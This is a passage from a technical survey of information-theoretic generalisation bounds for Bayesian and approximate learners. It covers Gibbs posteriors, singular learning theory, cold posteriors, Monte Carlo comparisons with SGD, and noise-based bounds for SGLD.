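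Exact inference with the wrong prior can add little prediction error. By the data-processing inequality, two priors are no easier to tell apart from the data than from θ itself. Jeon and colleagues use this to show that the total extra error is at most the divergence of the true prior from the learner's. If all coins have θ below 1/2 and the learner allows any θ, the extra error is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, over any number of flips. The extra error is much larger if the learner instead rules out every θ above 1/2 but half of all coins have such a θ. The divergence is then infinite, and the extra error averages about 0.097 nats per flip in the long run.

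A learner who doesn't know the prior can still guarantee a limit on its total excess for every θ. Haussler and Opper restate a theorem that the smallest such limit equals the largest value of I(θ;S) over all priors.

### Sampling parameters from the posterior

The identity concerns averaged predictions, whereas the theorem for arbitrary algorithms concerns a learner that outputs one set of parameters W. A learner that samples W from the exact posterior connects the two. Such a W has the same distribution given S as θ does. The pair (W,S) therefore has the same joint distribution as (θ,S), and

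I(W;S) = I(θ;S).

One obstacle remains before this value can go into the bound on the gap, which requires independent examples. When θ is random, the examples are not independent: a run of heads makes the next head more likely. They are independent once θ is fixed, so the theorem applies separately for each θ, with the information that W and S share when the data come from P_θ. The square root is concave, so averaging over the prior gives

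average over θ of |expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S|θ)/n).

The learner receives only the data S, so W depends on θ only through S. Expanding I(W;S,θ) in two ways with the chain rule then gives I(W;S|θ) = I(W;S) − I(W;θ), which is at most I(W;S). If W is an exact posterior sample, I(W;S) equals I(θ;S), so I(θ;S) can replace I(W;S|θ) in the bound.

This last step can loosen the bound a lot. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the loss is the error rate of a learner who guesses heads when W exceeds 1/2. Using I(θ;S) = 3.04 nats bounds the gap by 0.039, but I(W;S|θ) is only about 0.35 nats, which bounds it by 0.013. With many flips, the posterior's centre varies around θ about as much as W varies around that centre. The variance of W given θ alone is therefore about twice its variance once S is known, which makes I(W;S|θ) about (1/2) log 2 nats. This amount stays the same as the number of flips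 grows, while I(θ;S) keeps rising.

Xu and Raginsky use the matching joint distributions to show that, if the inputs carry no information about θ, √(2σ² I(W;S)/n) is also an upper bound on the excess risk of the best possible learner. Here W is an exact posterior sample.

If the sampler is approximate or uses the wrong prior, the equality I(W;S) = I(θ;S) fails, because W no longer has the distribution of θ given S. The information in W can then be lower, as with a sampler that ignores the data, where it is zero, or higher, as with one that always returns the posterior's peak, where it is typically infinite if the data and parameters are continuous. The inequality I(W;S|θ) ≤ I(W;S) still holds, and so does the bound on the gap if it uses the information in W. But I(θ;S), which can often be calculated, no longer gives the value of I(W;S).

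Some Bayesian results do not need the exact posterior. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, prove an inequality for any way of choosing W at random from the data, even if no member of the family is the true distribution. In its simplest case it reads

expected distance from the truth ≤ expected excess training loss + 2 I(S;W)/n.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, a relative of the KL divergence, and the excess training loss is the log-loss of W on the training set minus that of the true distribution. For logistic regression with d parameters, where stochastic gradient steps fit a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the method gives an error of order d/n plus a separate term for the unfinished optimisation. Unlike the identity, this inequality bounds the error in terms of the learner's own information and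 training loss, so the bound can be far from the actual error.

### How large the information is

For a well-behaved family with d parameters, I(θ;S) grows like (d/2) log n. Each parameter has a prior range of fixed width, and n examples narrow it down to a width of about 1/√n, which takes (1/2) log n nats. Xu and Raginsky quote the full formula from earlier work:

I(θ;S) = (d/2) log(n/2πe) + h(θ) + (1/2) E[log det J(θ)] + a remainder that vanishes as n grows

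Here h(θ) is the differential entropy of the prior, a continuous version of entropy. The Fisher information matrix J(θ) measures how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to small changes in the parameters. For the coin, h(θ) is 0 and the term with J(θ) is 1, so the formula gives 3.035 nats for 1,000 flips. The exact value is 3.037 nats.

Dividing by n gives an average excess of about (d log n)/(2n) per example. The excess on the next example is lower, about d/(2n), because most of the learning happens early. After 1,000 coin flips, the average excess is 0.0030 nats per flip, while the excess on the next flip is about 0.0005 nats.

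The formula assumes that n is large for the given d, which is rarely true of neural networks. For the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, (d/2) log n is 8.9 million nats. But the training labels, which fall into ten classes, contain at most about 115,000 nats of information. A learner that gives every class a probability of 1/10 has a total log loss no greater than that, so the parameter count provides no useful guarantee here.

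Jeon and Van Roy derive bounds for finite n by asking how precisely a learner must know θ. Let R(ε) be the smallest amount of information about θ that allows predictions with an average excess of at most ε. They show that, for every ε, the exact learner's average excess is at most R(ε)/n + ε and at least the smaller of R(ε)/n and ε. Jeon and colleagues use this approach to bound the average excess for text generated by a transformer with random weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is proportional to the parameter count times the number of layers, divided by the length of the text.

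### Singular models and the learning coefficient

The (d/2) log n law also requires a regular model, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Neural networks are not regular. For example, a hidden unit's input weights have no effect if its output weight is zero. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists neural networks among the singular, or non-regular, models, along with mixtures of Gaussians and hidden Markov models.

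Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a number λ called the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the fraction of the prior with a population loss within ε of the best possible shrinks as ε decreases. For small ε, this fraction scales as ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

A network with two weights shows the effect. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, so its excess squared error is proportional to a²b², which is small whenever either weight is near zero. In a regular model with excess a² + b², the excess is small only when both weights are near zero. If the weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the fraction of parameters with an excess below 0.0001 is 0.008% in the regular model and 5.6% when the excess is a²b². The regular model has λ = 1, which is d/2, while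 the network has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Watanabe's main theorem describes the marginal likelihood for one fixed true distribution as n grows:

−log M(S) = n L_S(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability

Here L_S(w₀) is the training log-loss of the best parameter w₀. If the family contains the true distribution, w₀ predicts as well as the observer who knows θ, so the exact learner's total excess is about λ log n. Averaging this excess over the prior gives I(θ;S). In the network with two weights, a random draw from the prior almost never has ab exactly zero. But for any other product c, all the parameters on the curve ab = c are equally good, so λ is still 1/2. I(θ;S) therefore also grows like (1/2) log n instead of log n.

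For larger networks, λ can be much lower than d/2. Wang and Yang (2026) explain in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* that λ effectively counts only the directions in which the loss changes. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) notes that λ is at most d/2 when the family contains the true distribution. Kurumadani (2024) points out in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that there is no broadly applicable method for calculating λ exactly, although researchers have solved particular models.

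*Dead Directions* (2026) explains that Watanabe's theory uses different quantities for the exact learner's error on new data and its generalisation gap. After n examples, the learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient. The gap between its training loss and its loss on new data is about 2ν/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, depends on how much predictions for each training example vary across the posterior. A small λ therefore implies good predictions but not necessarily a small gap.

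These results describe exact Bayesian learners. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is a central open question whether λ also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

### Bushnaq's bound

The identity assumes that θ is drawn from the learner's prior, which is hard to believe of a neural network's weights. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound without this assumption. The learner still starts from a prior over weights, such as a uniform one, and updates it exactly, but the true process can be any that some weights w* predict reasonably well.

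Choose a tolerance ε, and consider all the weights whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and label. Let V be the fraction of the prior that they occupy. Then

total expected log-loss of the exact learner ≤ total expected log-loss of w* + log(1/V) + nε.

Because the learner updates exactly, the product of its predicted probabilities for the n labels equals the marginal likelihood, which is the average over the prior of the probability that each w gives to all n labels. Leaving out the contribution of every w outside the chosen set can only lower this average. Each w inside the set gives the labels at least exp(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them, so the marginal likelihood is at least V × exp(−nε) times the probability under w*. Taking the negative logarithm gives the bound. The proof fails at the first step for an approximate learner,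 because the product of its predicted probabilities does not equal the marginal likelihood.

The argument does not require the inputs to be independent or to come from a single distribution. Bushnaq's example is a classifier that is trained on photographs of animals outdoors and is then given photographs of animals indoors. The term log(1/V), the number of nats needed to specify w* to within the tolerance, plays the role that I(θ;S) plays in the identity.

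Generality makes the bound looser, as the coin shows. Suppose the coin is fair, w* is 1/2, and the learner has a uniform prior. Then V is 1 − exp(−ε), and with the best choice of ε the bound on the learner's excess after 1,000 flips is 7.9 nats, compared with an actual excess of 2.7. Bushnaq's bound grows like log n here, while the excess grows like (1/2) log n, because the tolerance applies to each log-probability. Keeping these within ε requires w to be within about ε/2 of 1/2, whereas keeping the average excess below ε allows w to be off by about √(ε/2).

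Bushnaq compares log(1/V) with the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, which uses the weights whose average excess on the training distribution is below ε. He suggests that log(1/V) will tend to be smaller. But when w* gives the true probabilities, log(1/V) must be larger, because weights that match w* on every input also match it on average, so the stricter condition leaves a smaller V. How much larger it is for real networks is unknown, and Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods that researchers use to estimate λ could measure the difference.

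He modelled the argument on Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all computer programs, with short programs weighted most heavily. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a direct link to the learning coefficient λ. For any Bayesian model that a computer can evaluate to any desired precision, under mild smoothness conditions, they construct a single program that generates any dataset with nearly the probability the model assigns it (its marginal likelihood). The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(π²/6), or about 5.2, however long the dataset is. Under Watanabe's conditions, the total log loss of Solomonoff induction therefore exceeds that of the model's best parameter by at most about λ log n nats, plus a term that does not grow with n.

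Bushnaq's bound limits the total excess prediction error, which could be concentrated on later examples if the data change. Suppose that w* gives the true probabilities, that log(1/V) is 10,000 nats at a tolerance of 0.001, and that the learner sees 900,000 outdoor photographs followed by 100,000 indoor ones. The total excess is at most 11,000 nats, or 0.011 per photograph. But all of it could fall on the indoor photographs, at 0.11 nats each, and even this figure assumes that the learner keeps updating on the indoor labels. If training stops after the outdoor photographs, the bound allows an excess of about 10,900 nats on every indoor photograph, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

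## The Gibbs posterior and the cost of approximate inference

A learner can lower its training loss by storing more about the training set, but the bound on its generalisation gap then rises. Xu and Raginsky therefore look for the algorithm that minimises

expected training loss + (1/β) × I(S;W),

where a larger β puts more weight on fitting the data. The information depends on the unknown μ, so they replace it with the upper bound from the golden formula, the average of D(P(W|S)‖Q) for a prior Q fixed in advance. The solution is the Gibbs posterior, and the ordinary Bayesian posterior is a special case of it.

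### Why the Gibbs posterior is optimal

With I(S;W) replaced by the divergence from Q, the problem splits into a separate one for each training set s. Define

G_s(w) = Q(w) × exp(−β L_s(w)) / C_s,

where C_s is the average of exp(−β L_s(w)) over Q, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any distribution P over parameters, taking the logarithm of P(w)/G_s(w) and averaging over P gives

average training loss under P + (1/β) D(P‖Q) = (1/β) D(P‖G_s) − (1/β) log C_s.

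Only the first term on the right depends on P. It is zero when P is G_s and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs posterior G_s is the unique minimiser. If approximate inference returns any other P, the objective is exactly D(P‖G_s)/β above its minimum.

At β = 0 the learner ignores the data and samples from Q. As β grows, it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training loss. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that log-loss gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior when β = n (in the notation used here). The factor exp(−n L_s(w)) is then the product of the probabilities that w gives to the n examples, so the formula for G_s is Bayes' rule.

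### How β limits the gap

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. Replacing one training example changes the training loss of any w by at most 1/n. This changes exp(−β L_s(w)) by a factor of at most exp(β/n), and C_s by no more than that, so the probability of w changes by a factor of at most exp(2β/n). Replacing all n examples in turn changes it by at most exp(2β), and therefore

I(S;W) ≤ 2β.

The general theorem then bounds the gap by √(β/n). Xu and Raginsky also quote a sharper result from earlier work by Raginsky and colleagues:

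|expected gap| ≤ β/(2n).

At β = n, this bound is 1/2 however many examples there are. That is useless for a two-class problem, where even the look-up table has a gap of only 1/2. The bound is even weaker for log-loss, which has a wider range. If a network never gives a label a probability below 1%, its log-loss lies between 0 and 4.6 nats, and the bound at β = n is 10.6 nats.

The bound is more useful when β is well below n. Suppose the learner chooses among k classifiers and Q gives each the same probability. The Gibbs posterior minimises the objective, so it does at least as well as a learner that always returns the best classifier. Xu and Raginsky use this to show that the expected excess risk is at most (log k)/β + β/(2n). For 1,000 classifiers and 60,000 examples, the best β is about 910, which limits the expected excess risk to about 1.5 percentage points. The best β grows only in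 proportion to √n, whereas Bayes' rule corresponds to β = n.

### An exact formula for the gap

For the Gibbs posterior, the expected gap also has an exact formula. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

expected gap = [I(S;W) + lautum information]/β.

The lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards) is the KL divergence from the product of the marginal distributions of S and W to their joint distribution, with the arguments in the opposite order from mutual information. The sum in brackets is the symmetrised KL information.

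The proof is short. Adding the two divergences cancels the terms in P(W), which leaves the average of log P(W|S) over the actual pair minus its average over an independent pair. For the Gibbs posterior,

log P(W|S) = log Q(W) − β L_S(W) − log C_S.

The first term depends only on W and the last only on S, so each has the same average over actual and independent pairs and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This leaves β times the expected generalisation gap, which is the average training loss over independent pairs minus the average over actual pairs.

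The formula also gives a short proof of the bound β/(2n). The lautum information is never negative, so I(S;W) is at most β times the gap. Substituting this into the general theorem gives gap ≤ √(2σ²β × gap/n), and hence gap ≤ 2σ²β/n. For losses between 0 and 1, σ is 1/2 and this bound is β/(2n).

To compare these quantities, suppose that 1,000 labels are fair coin flips and the learner has two classifiers, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Q gives each a probability of 1/2, and the loss is the error rate.

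| β | Mutual information (nats) | Lautum information (nats) | Expected gap | Bound √(I(S;W)/(2n)) | Bound β/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.757 | 0.0110 | 0.0131 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.652 | 11.9 | 0.0126 | 0.0181 | 0.5 |

The mutual information cannot exceed log 2, because there are only two classifiers. The lautum information has no such limit and grows in proportion to β once β is large, so the formula gives a finite gap even as the bound β/(2n) becomes vacuous.

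The exact Bayesian posterior can also have a very small gap, even though the bound at β = n is useless. Aminian and colleagues calculate the gap for estimating a mean under squared error. With 1,000 draws from a Gaussian of variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the mutual information is 0.346 nats and the lautum information is 0.653 nats. Log-loss here is half the squared error, up to a constant, so the Bayesian posterior corresponds to β = 500 for squared error. The gap is the sum of the two information terms divided by β, which is 0.999/500, or 0.0020.

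The formula is specific to the Gibbs posterior because the proof needs log P(W|S) to contain the training loss multiplied by −β. The earlier learner, which stores the label of the first example and gets it wrong one time in ten, has mutual information of 0.368 nats and lautum information of 0.511 nats, a total of 0.879. For this learner, log P(W|S) is a constant minus log 9 times the loss on the first example alone. Dividing 0.879 by log 9 therefore gives the gap on that one example, 0.4, while the gap on the whole training set is 0.4/n. If the learner always stores the label correctly, the lautum information is infinite, although the gap is only 1/(2n). Even rounding the weights of a Gibbs sample can break the formula. Aminian and colleagues note that rounding cannot increase the symmetrised information, but this does not show that the gap falls, because the rounded weights no longer follow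 a Gibbs posterior.

Practitioners cannot evaluate the formula directly, since both kinds of information depend on μ.

### Infinitely wide networks

Some information quantities can be computed when the model is simple enough for exact inference. Infinitely wide networks are the main example in deep learning. If the weights are random and Gaussian, the outputs of such a network on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix K depends only on the architecture and the inputs.

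Take a regression problem in which each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance v. The information between the true function and n labels is then

(1/2) log det(I + K/v),

where I is the identity matrix. With 1,000 examples, and both the outputs and the noise having variance 1, this is 347 nats if the outputs at different inputs are independent but only 3.5 nats if they are all equal. The number of weights, which is infinite, does not appear. What matters is how strongly the architecture ties the outputs for different inputs together.

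Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, do a similar calculation for two-class problems. Imagine drawing random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. This samples from the exact posterior for a likelihood of 1 if the network fits all the labels and 0 otherwise. If V is the fraction of the prior that fits, the divergence of this posterior from the prior is log(1/V). For an infinitely wide network, V is the probability that n correlated Gaussian numbers all have the correct signs, and Bernstein and Yue derive a closed-form upper bound on log(1/V). With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the average error of the fitting networks is at most

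[log(1/V) + log(2n/δ)]/(n − 1).

If log(1/V) is 100 nats for 1,000 examples, the bound limits the error to at most 11% with 99% confidence. If the outputs were independent, V would be 2^(−1,000) and the bound would be about 71%, which is worse than guessing. In experiments, the bound was non-vacuous and correlated with the test error of finite-width networks. It covers the average over all networks that fit the data, so it applies to a trained network only if training picks a fairly typical one.

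Ordinary training of the same infinitely wide networks gives a very different result. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under squared loss. Only the starting weights are random. They calculate the divergence of the distribution of trained weights from that of the starting weights, which is an upper bound on the information between weights and data. This bound contains a term proportional to training time, so it grows without limit as training continues.

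Gradient flow pulls networks with different starting weights towards the same predictions on the training set. In the directions that affect those predictions, the spread of the weights shrinks towards zero, so the divergence rises. A Bayesian learner that assumes noisy labels keeps some spread in every direction. As Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi point out, infinitely wide networks can still generalise well, so the bound becomes vacuous late in training even when the generalisation gap is small.

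### What survives approximation

Exact posteriors are intractable for ordinary networks, so a common substitute is variational inference, which picks the distribution q from a manageable family that minimises the divergence of q from the posterior. With log-loss and β = n, the identity for the Gibbs posterior makes this equivalent to minimising the average training loss under q plus D(q‖Q)/β. The usual family is mean-field, in which each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the others.

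The divergence D(q‖Q) remains useful even when q is a crude approximation. The golden formula holds for any algorithm, so if W is drawn at random from q, the average of D(q‖Q) over training sets is an upper bound on that algorithm's I(S;W). The bound does not cover deploying only the mean of q, which is a different algorithm and may have infinite mutual information.

A regression model with two weights illustrates the effect of approximate inference. Both inputs always equal 1, so the prediction is w₁ + w₂. The true weights come from a standard Gaussian prior, and the learner receives 100 labels with noise of variance 1. The data determine the sum of the weights accurately but provide no information about their difference. A mean-field distribution cannot represent a precise sum with an uncertain difference, because it treats the weights as independent.

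| | Exact posterior | Mean-field | Mean-field, variances halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.502 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Variance of the prediction | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
| Information between S and W (nats) | 2.65 | 2.31 | 2.65 |
| Average divergence from the prior (nats) | 2.65 | 4.12 | 4.81 |

For the exact posterior, the divergence from the prior equals the mutual information, because the posterior averaged over training sets is the prior. For the mean-field learner, the divergence is still an upper bound on the mutual information, but it is 1.8 nats too high because the learner's distribution over the difference between the weights is far too narrow for every training set.

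The mean-field learner underestimates the variance of each weight but overestimates the variance of its predictions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in linear regression with a Gaussian prior of equal variance in every direction, the mean-field variance of the predictions is never lower than the exact variance when averaged over the training inputs. The paper also shows that with many weights, mean-field inference can fail to reduce the prior uncertainty at all. With 10,000 weights, every input equal to 0.01, and again 100 labels, the exact posterior reduces the variance of the prediction from 1 to 0.0099, but the mean-field approximation reduces it only to 0.99.

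Halving the variances in the two-weight example makes the predictions almost identical to the exact ones. This result bears on a long-running dispute about whether Bayesian inference suits neural networks.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that networks predict better when the posterior is sharpened. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T = 1 is Bayes' rule and a lower temperature T concentrates the distribution more. This is equivalent to counting every example 1/T times and raising the prior to the same power, which gives a Gibbs posterior with β = n/T.

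They sampled the weights with a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent related to SGLD and averaged the samples' predictions. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was clearly better at temperatures below 1/10 than at T = 1, and stayed better down to 1/10,000. For a network that classifies IMDB film reviews, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2. In both cases the average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained by ordinary SGD. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound β/(2n) is 5 at T = 1/10, so the settings that predicted best were even further from a useful guarantee than Bayes' rule (T = 1).

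Wenzel and colleagues tried to rule out poor sampling as the cause. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, their sampler's results agreed with those of a more accurate method, and T = 1 was best. On the real data, changing the batch size or the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. They concluded that the sampling was accurate enough and that the prior was at least part of the cause.

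Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, describe one way the prior could be at fault. Common priors imply that labels are much noisier than those in carefully labelled collections such as CIFAR-10. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this by better reflecting the belief that relabelling the training images would reveal little. On this view, a cold posterior can be closer to what the researchers believe than the nominal Bayesian posterior is.

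### Long Monte Carlo runs

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reached a different conclusion with far more computing power. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the posterior's surface. The method uses the whole training set at every step and, if run long enough, samples from the exact posterior. On 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. Three independent runs, or chains, on 512 specialised processors kept 240 samples each. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

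The table compares other methods with the averaged predictions of the Monte Carlo samples. Agreement is the share of test images on which both predict the same class. Total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities, from 0 for identical predictions to 1. The first row compares one chain with the other two combined, to show how much the Monte Carlo predictions vary between chains.

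| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |

The average of 50 separately trained networks, which has no explicit Bayesian justification, is closer to the reference than mean-field inference is. The 85.5% figure for one SGD network does not show how far SGD is from posterior sampling, because a single draw from the exact posterior would also disagree with the average of many draws.

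At T = 1 the Monte Carlo average predicted better than SGD and better than the average of 50 SGD networks. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which Wenzel and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. Randomly altered copies of an image add evidence not counted in the likelihood, so some sharpening of the posterior may be appropriate.

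Wenzel and colleagues had also tested a version of the CIFAR-10 network without augmentation. They called the result slightly inconclusive but thought the effect remained, whereas Izmailov and colleagues describe the performance at T = 1 in the same experiment as nearly optimal.

Wenzel and colleagues did not use augmentation on film reviews, so it cannot explain their results there. With the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss. They used a more accurate sampler and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so the sampler or the prior probably accounts for the difference.

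On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, exact inference, approximated by a Monte Carlo average, was less accurate than the average of 50 SGD networks (70.9% against 77.0%).

### Newer evidence on approximation

Odgers and colleagues identify another reason cooling can help, one that applies even when the model is correct. In their linear regressions the prior and the noise level are correct and there is no augmentation, yet cooling a mean-field posterior can improve its predictions by correcting the excess variance that the approximation introduced. This correction works only for inputs that resemble the training data. In the example with two weights, an input of (1, −1) has an exact predictive variance of 2 but a mean-field variance of 0.02, and cooling makes this underestimate worse.

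In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested whether the prior or the approximation method matters more. They trained networks without data augmentation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. For each method, they tried four prior families at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Changing the prior family made little difference. Mean-field methods improved markedly at lower temperatures, while methods that train a group of networks and push their weights apart were fairly stable across temperatures.

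This weakens the case for concluding that the prior is wrong whenever an approximate method prefers a low temperature. The prior may still be responsible in other settings, since Cheng and colleagues tested only simple families with fixed settings and did not run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also note that Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect persisted when augmentation was treated in a properly Bayesian way, so augmentation does not fully explain it either.

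### Is SGD a posterior sampler?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They treated trained networks as equivalent if they made the same predictions on a set of test images. They compared how often SGD produced a given set of predictions with the probability of those predictions under the Bayesian posterior, which they estimated using Gaussian processes. The two were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

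On one reading of the evidence, SGD behaves roughly like a posterior sampler. If so, the networks it finds are fairly typical of those that fit the data, and bounds such as Bernstein and Yue's are informative about them. The similarity between averaged SGD networks and the Monte Carlo reference supports this view, as does the correlation that Mingard and colleagues found.

The remaining differences support a less favourable reading. One Monte Carlo chain disagrees with the other two combined on about 6% of test images, while the averaged SGD networks disagree with the reference on 8.5%. The exact posterior is more accurate than SGD without augmentation, but Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and all 50,000 training images. A theory of exact posteriors does not yet cover the methods that give practitioners their best results.

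The first reading is reasonable for predictions, but it does not extend to I(S;W), which depends on the distribution of the weights. Many different weights give the same predictions, so two algorithms can predict alike while their weights carry very different amounts of information about the training data. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between their long Monte Carlo chains with the variation within them. The two were similar for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but for some weights the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions.

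## Deterministic training and added noise

The bound based on I(S;W) applies to any algorithm, but it is often uninformative for ordinary network training because I(S;W) is infinite. The standard remedy is to add noise to the weights. Some algorithms do this during training. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't, researchers add the noise only in the proof.

### Why the information is infinite

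Suppose a learner returns the mean W of a training set S of n = 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. Across training sets, W has a standard deviation of 0.1. Rounded to two decimals, W has an entropy of about 3.7 nats, all of which is information about S because S determines W exactly. Each further decimal adds log 10, or 2.3 nats. By the data-processing inequality, I(S;W) is at least the information in any rounded version of W, and since that grows without limit, I(S;W) is infinite. The same is true whenever a deterministic rule turns continuous data into weights that vary continuously. Yet the mean generalises well, with an expected generalisation gap of 2/n, or 0.02, under squared error.

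A random seed does not usually help. Let V be the seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Because V is independent of S, the chain rule gives

I(S;W) ≥ I(S;W|V) − H(V).

If training is deterministic once V is known, the first term on the right is infinite, and a 32-bit seed subtracts at most 22.2 nats from it.

Computers store finitely many bits, so the information is finite in practice, but its size depends on the number format. The mean of 100 numbers carries about 18 nats as a 32-bit floating-point number and about 38 as a 64-bit one, although the two versions make practically identical predictions. For a loss between 0 and 1, the resulting bounds on the generalisation error are 0.30 and 0.44. A network has far more weights, and the limit worked out earlier for a million 8-bit parameters was already vacuous. The actual information is much lower than this limit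 only if different training sets often lead to exactly the same stored weights. This is unlikely in a large network, where replacing one image can change the last few bits of many weights.

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that the mutual information between an input and a hidden layer can also be infinite for deterministic networks with continuous inputs. The paper makes it finite by binning, which groups nearby values together.

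### A sample mean with noise

Now let the learner release the mean plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. Over fresh training sets, W has variance 1/n + τ². For a given training set, its variance is only τ². The differential entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ log(2πev), and subtracting one entropy from the other gives

I(S;W) = ½ log(1 + 1/(nτ²)).

The table shows the result for n = 100, with the bound for a loss between 0 and 1. The last column shows how much the noise adds to the squared error on new data, which is 1.01 without noise.

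| Noise τ | Information (nats) | Bound on the gap | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.347 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.107 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.152 | 0.000001 |

The information grows without limit as τ shrinks, but only logarithmically. The number of parameters has a larger effect. If each example is a list of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers and the learner releases all 1,000 means with τ = 0.1, the information is 347 nats and the bound is 1.3, which is vacuous.

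Random starting weights can also act as noise if they come from a continuous distribution and training does not erase them. Suppose gradient descent starts from a standard Gaussian value and moves a tenth of the way to the sample mean at each step. After 100 steps, the noise remaining from the starting value has a standard deviation of 0.000027. The mutual information is then 8.2 nats, and each further step adds about 0.1.

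*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* offers a remedy that needs no noise: measure the information that W carries about each example Z_i separately. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the average over i of √(I(W;Z_i)/2). The exact mean of 100 numbers carries infinite information about the whole list but only 0.005 nats about any one of them, because the other 99 are unknown, so the bound is 0.050. The remedy fails if there are enough weights to recover a single example exactly, as there can be in a large network, so the paper also analyses noisy training.

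### Noise at every step

SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. SGLD does the same and then adds fresh Gaussian noise:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t g_t + N_t,

where η_t is the step size, g_t is the batch gradient and N_t has standard deviation τ_t in each of the d weights. The first information bound for training of this kind comes from Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*. They assume that no gradient is longer than L and that the choice of batches does not depend on the weights.

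The final weights are a function of the whole path W_1, ..., W_T, so by the data-processing inequality they carry no more information than the path does. The chain rule splits the path's information into steps:

I(S;W) ≤ I(S;W_1) + I(S;W_2|W_1) + ... + I(S;W_T|W_1,...,W_{T−1}).

Each term is the entropy of W_t given the earlier weights, minus its entropy given the earlier weights and S. The entropy subtracted is at least that of the noise, (d/2) log(2πeτ_t²), since the noise remains even for someone who knows the data and the batch. For the other entropy, the step from W_{t−1} to W_t has a mean squared length of at most η_t²L² + dτ_t². A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given mean squared length, so this entropy is at most (d/2) log(2πe(η_t²L² + dτ_t²)/d). The difference is the most that one step can leak:

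(d/2) log(1 + η_t²L²/(dτ_t²)) ≤ η_t²L²/(2τ_t²).

Adding up the steps and applying the general theorem gives

|expected gap| ≤ √((σ²/n) × the sum over t of η_t²L²/τ_t²).

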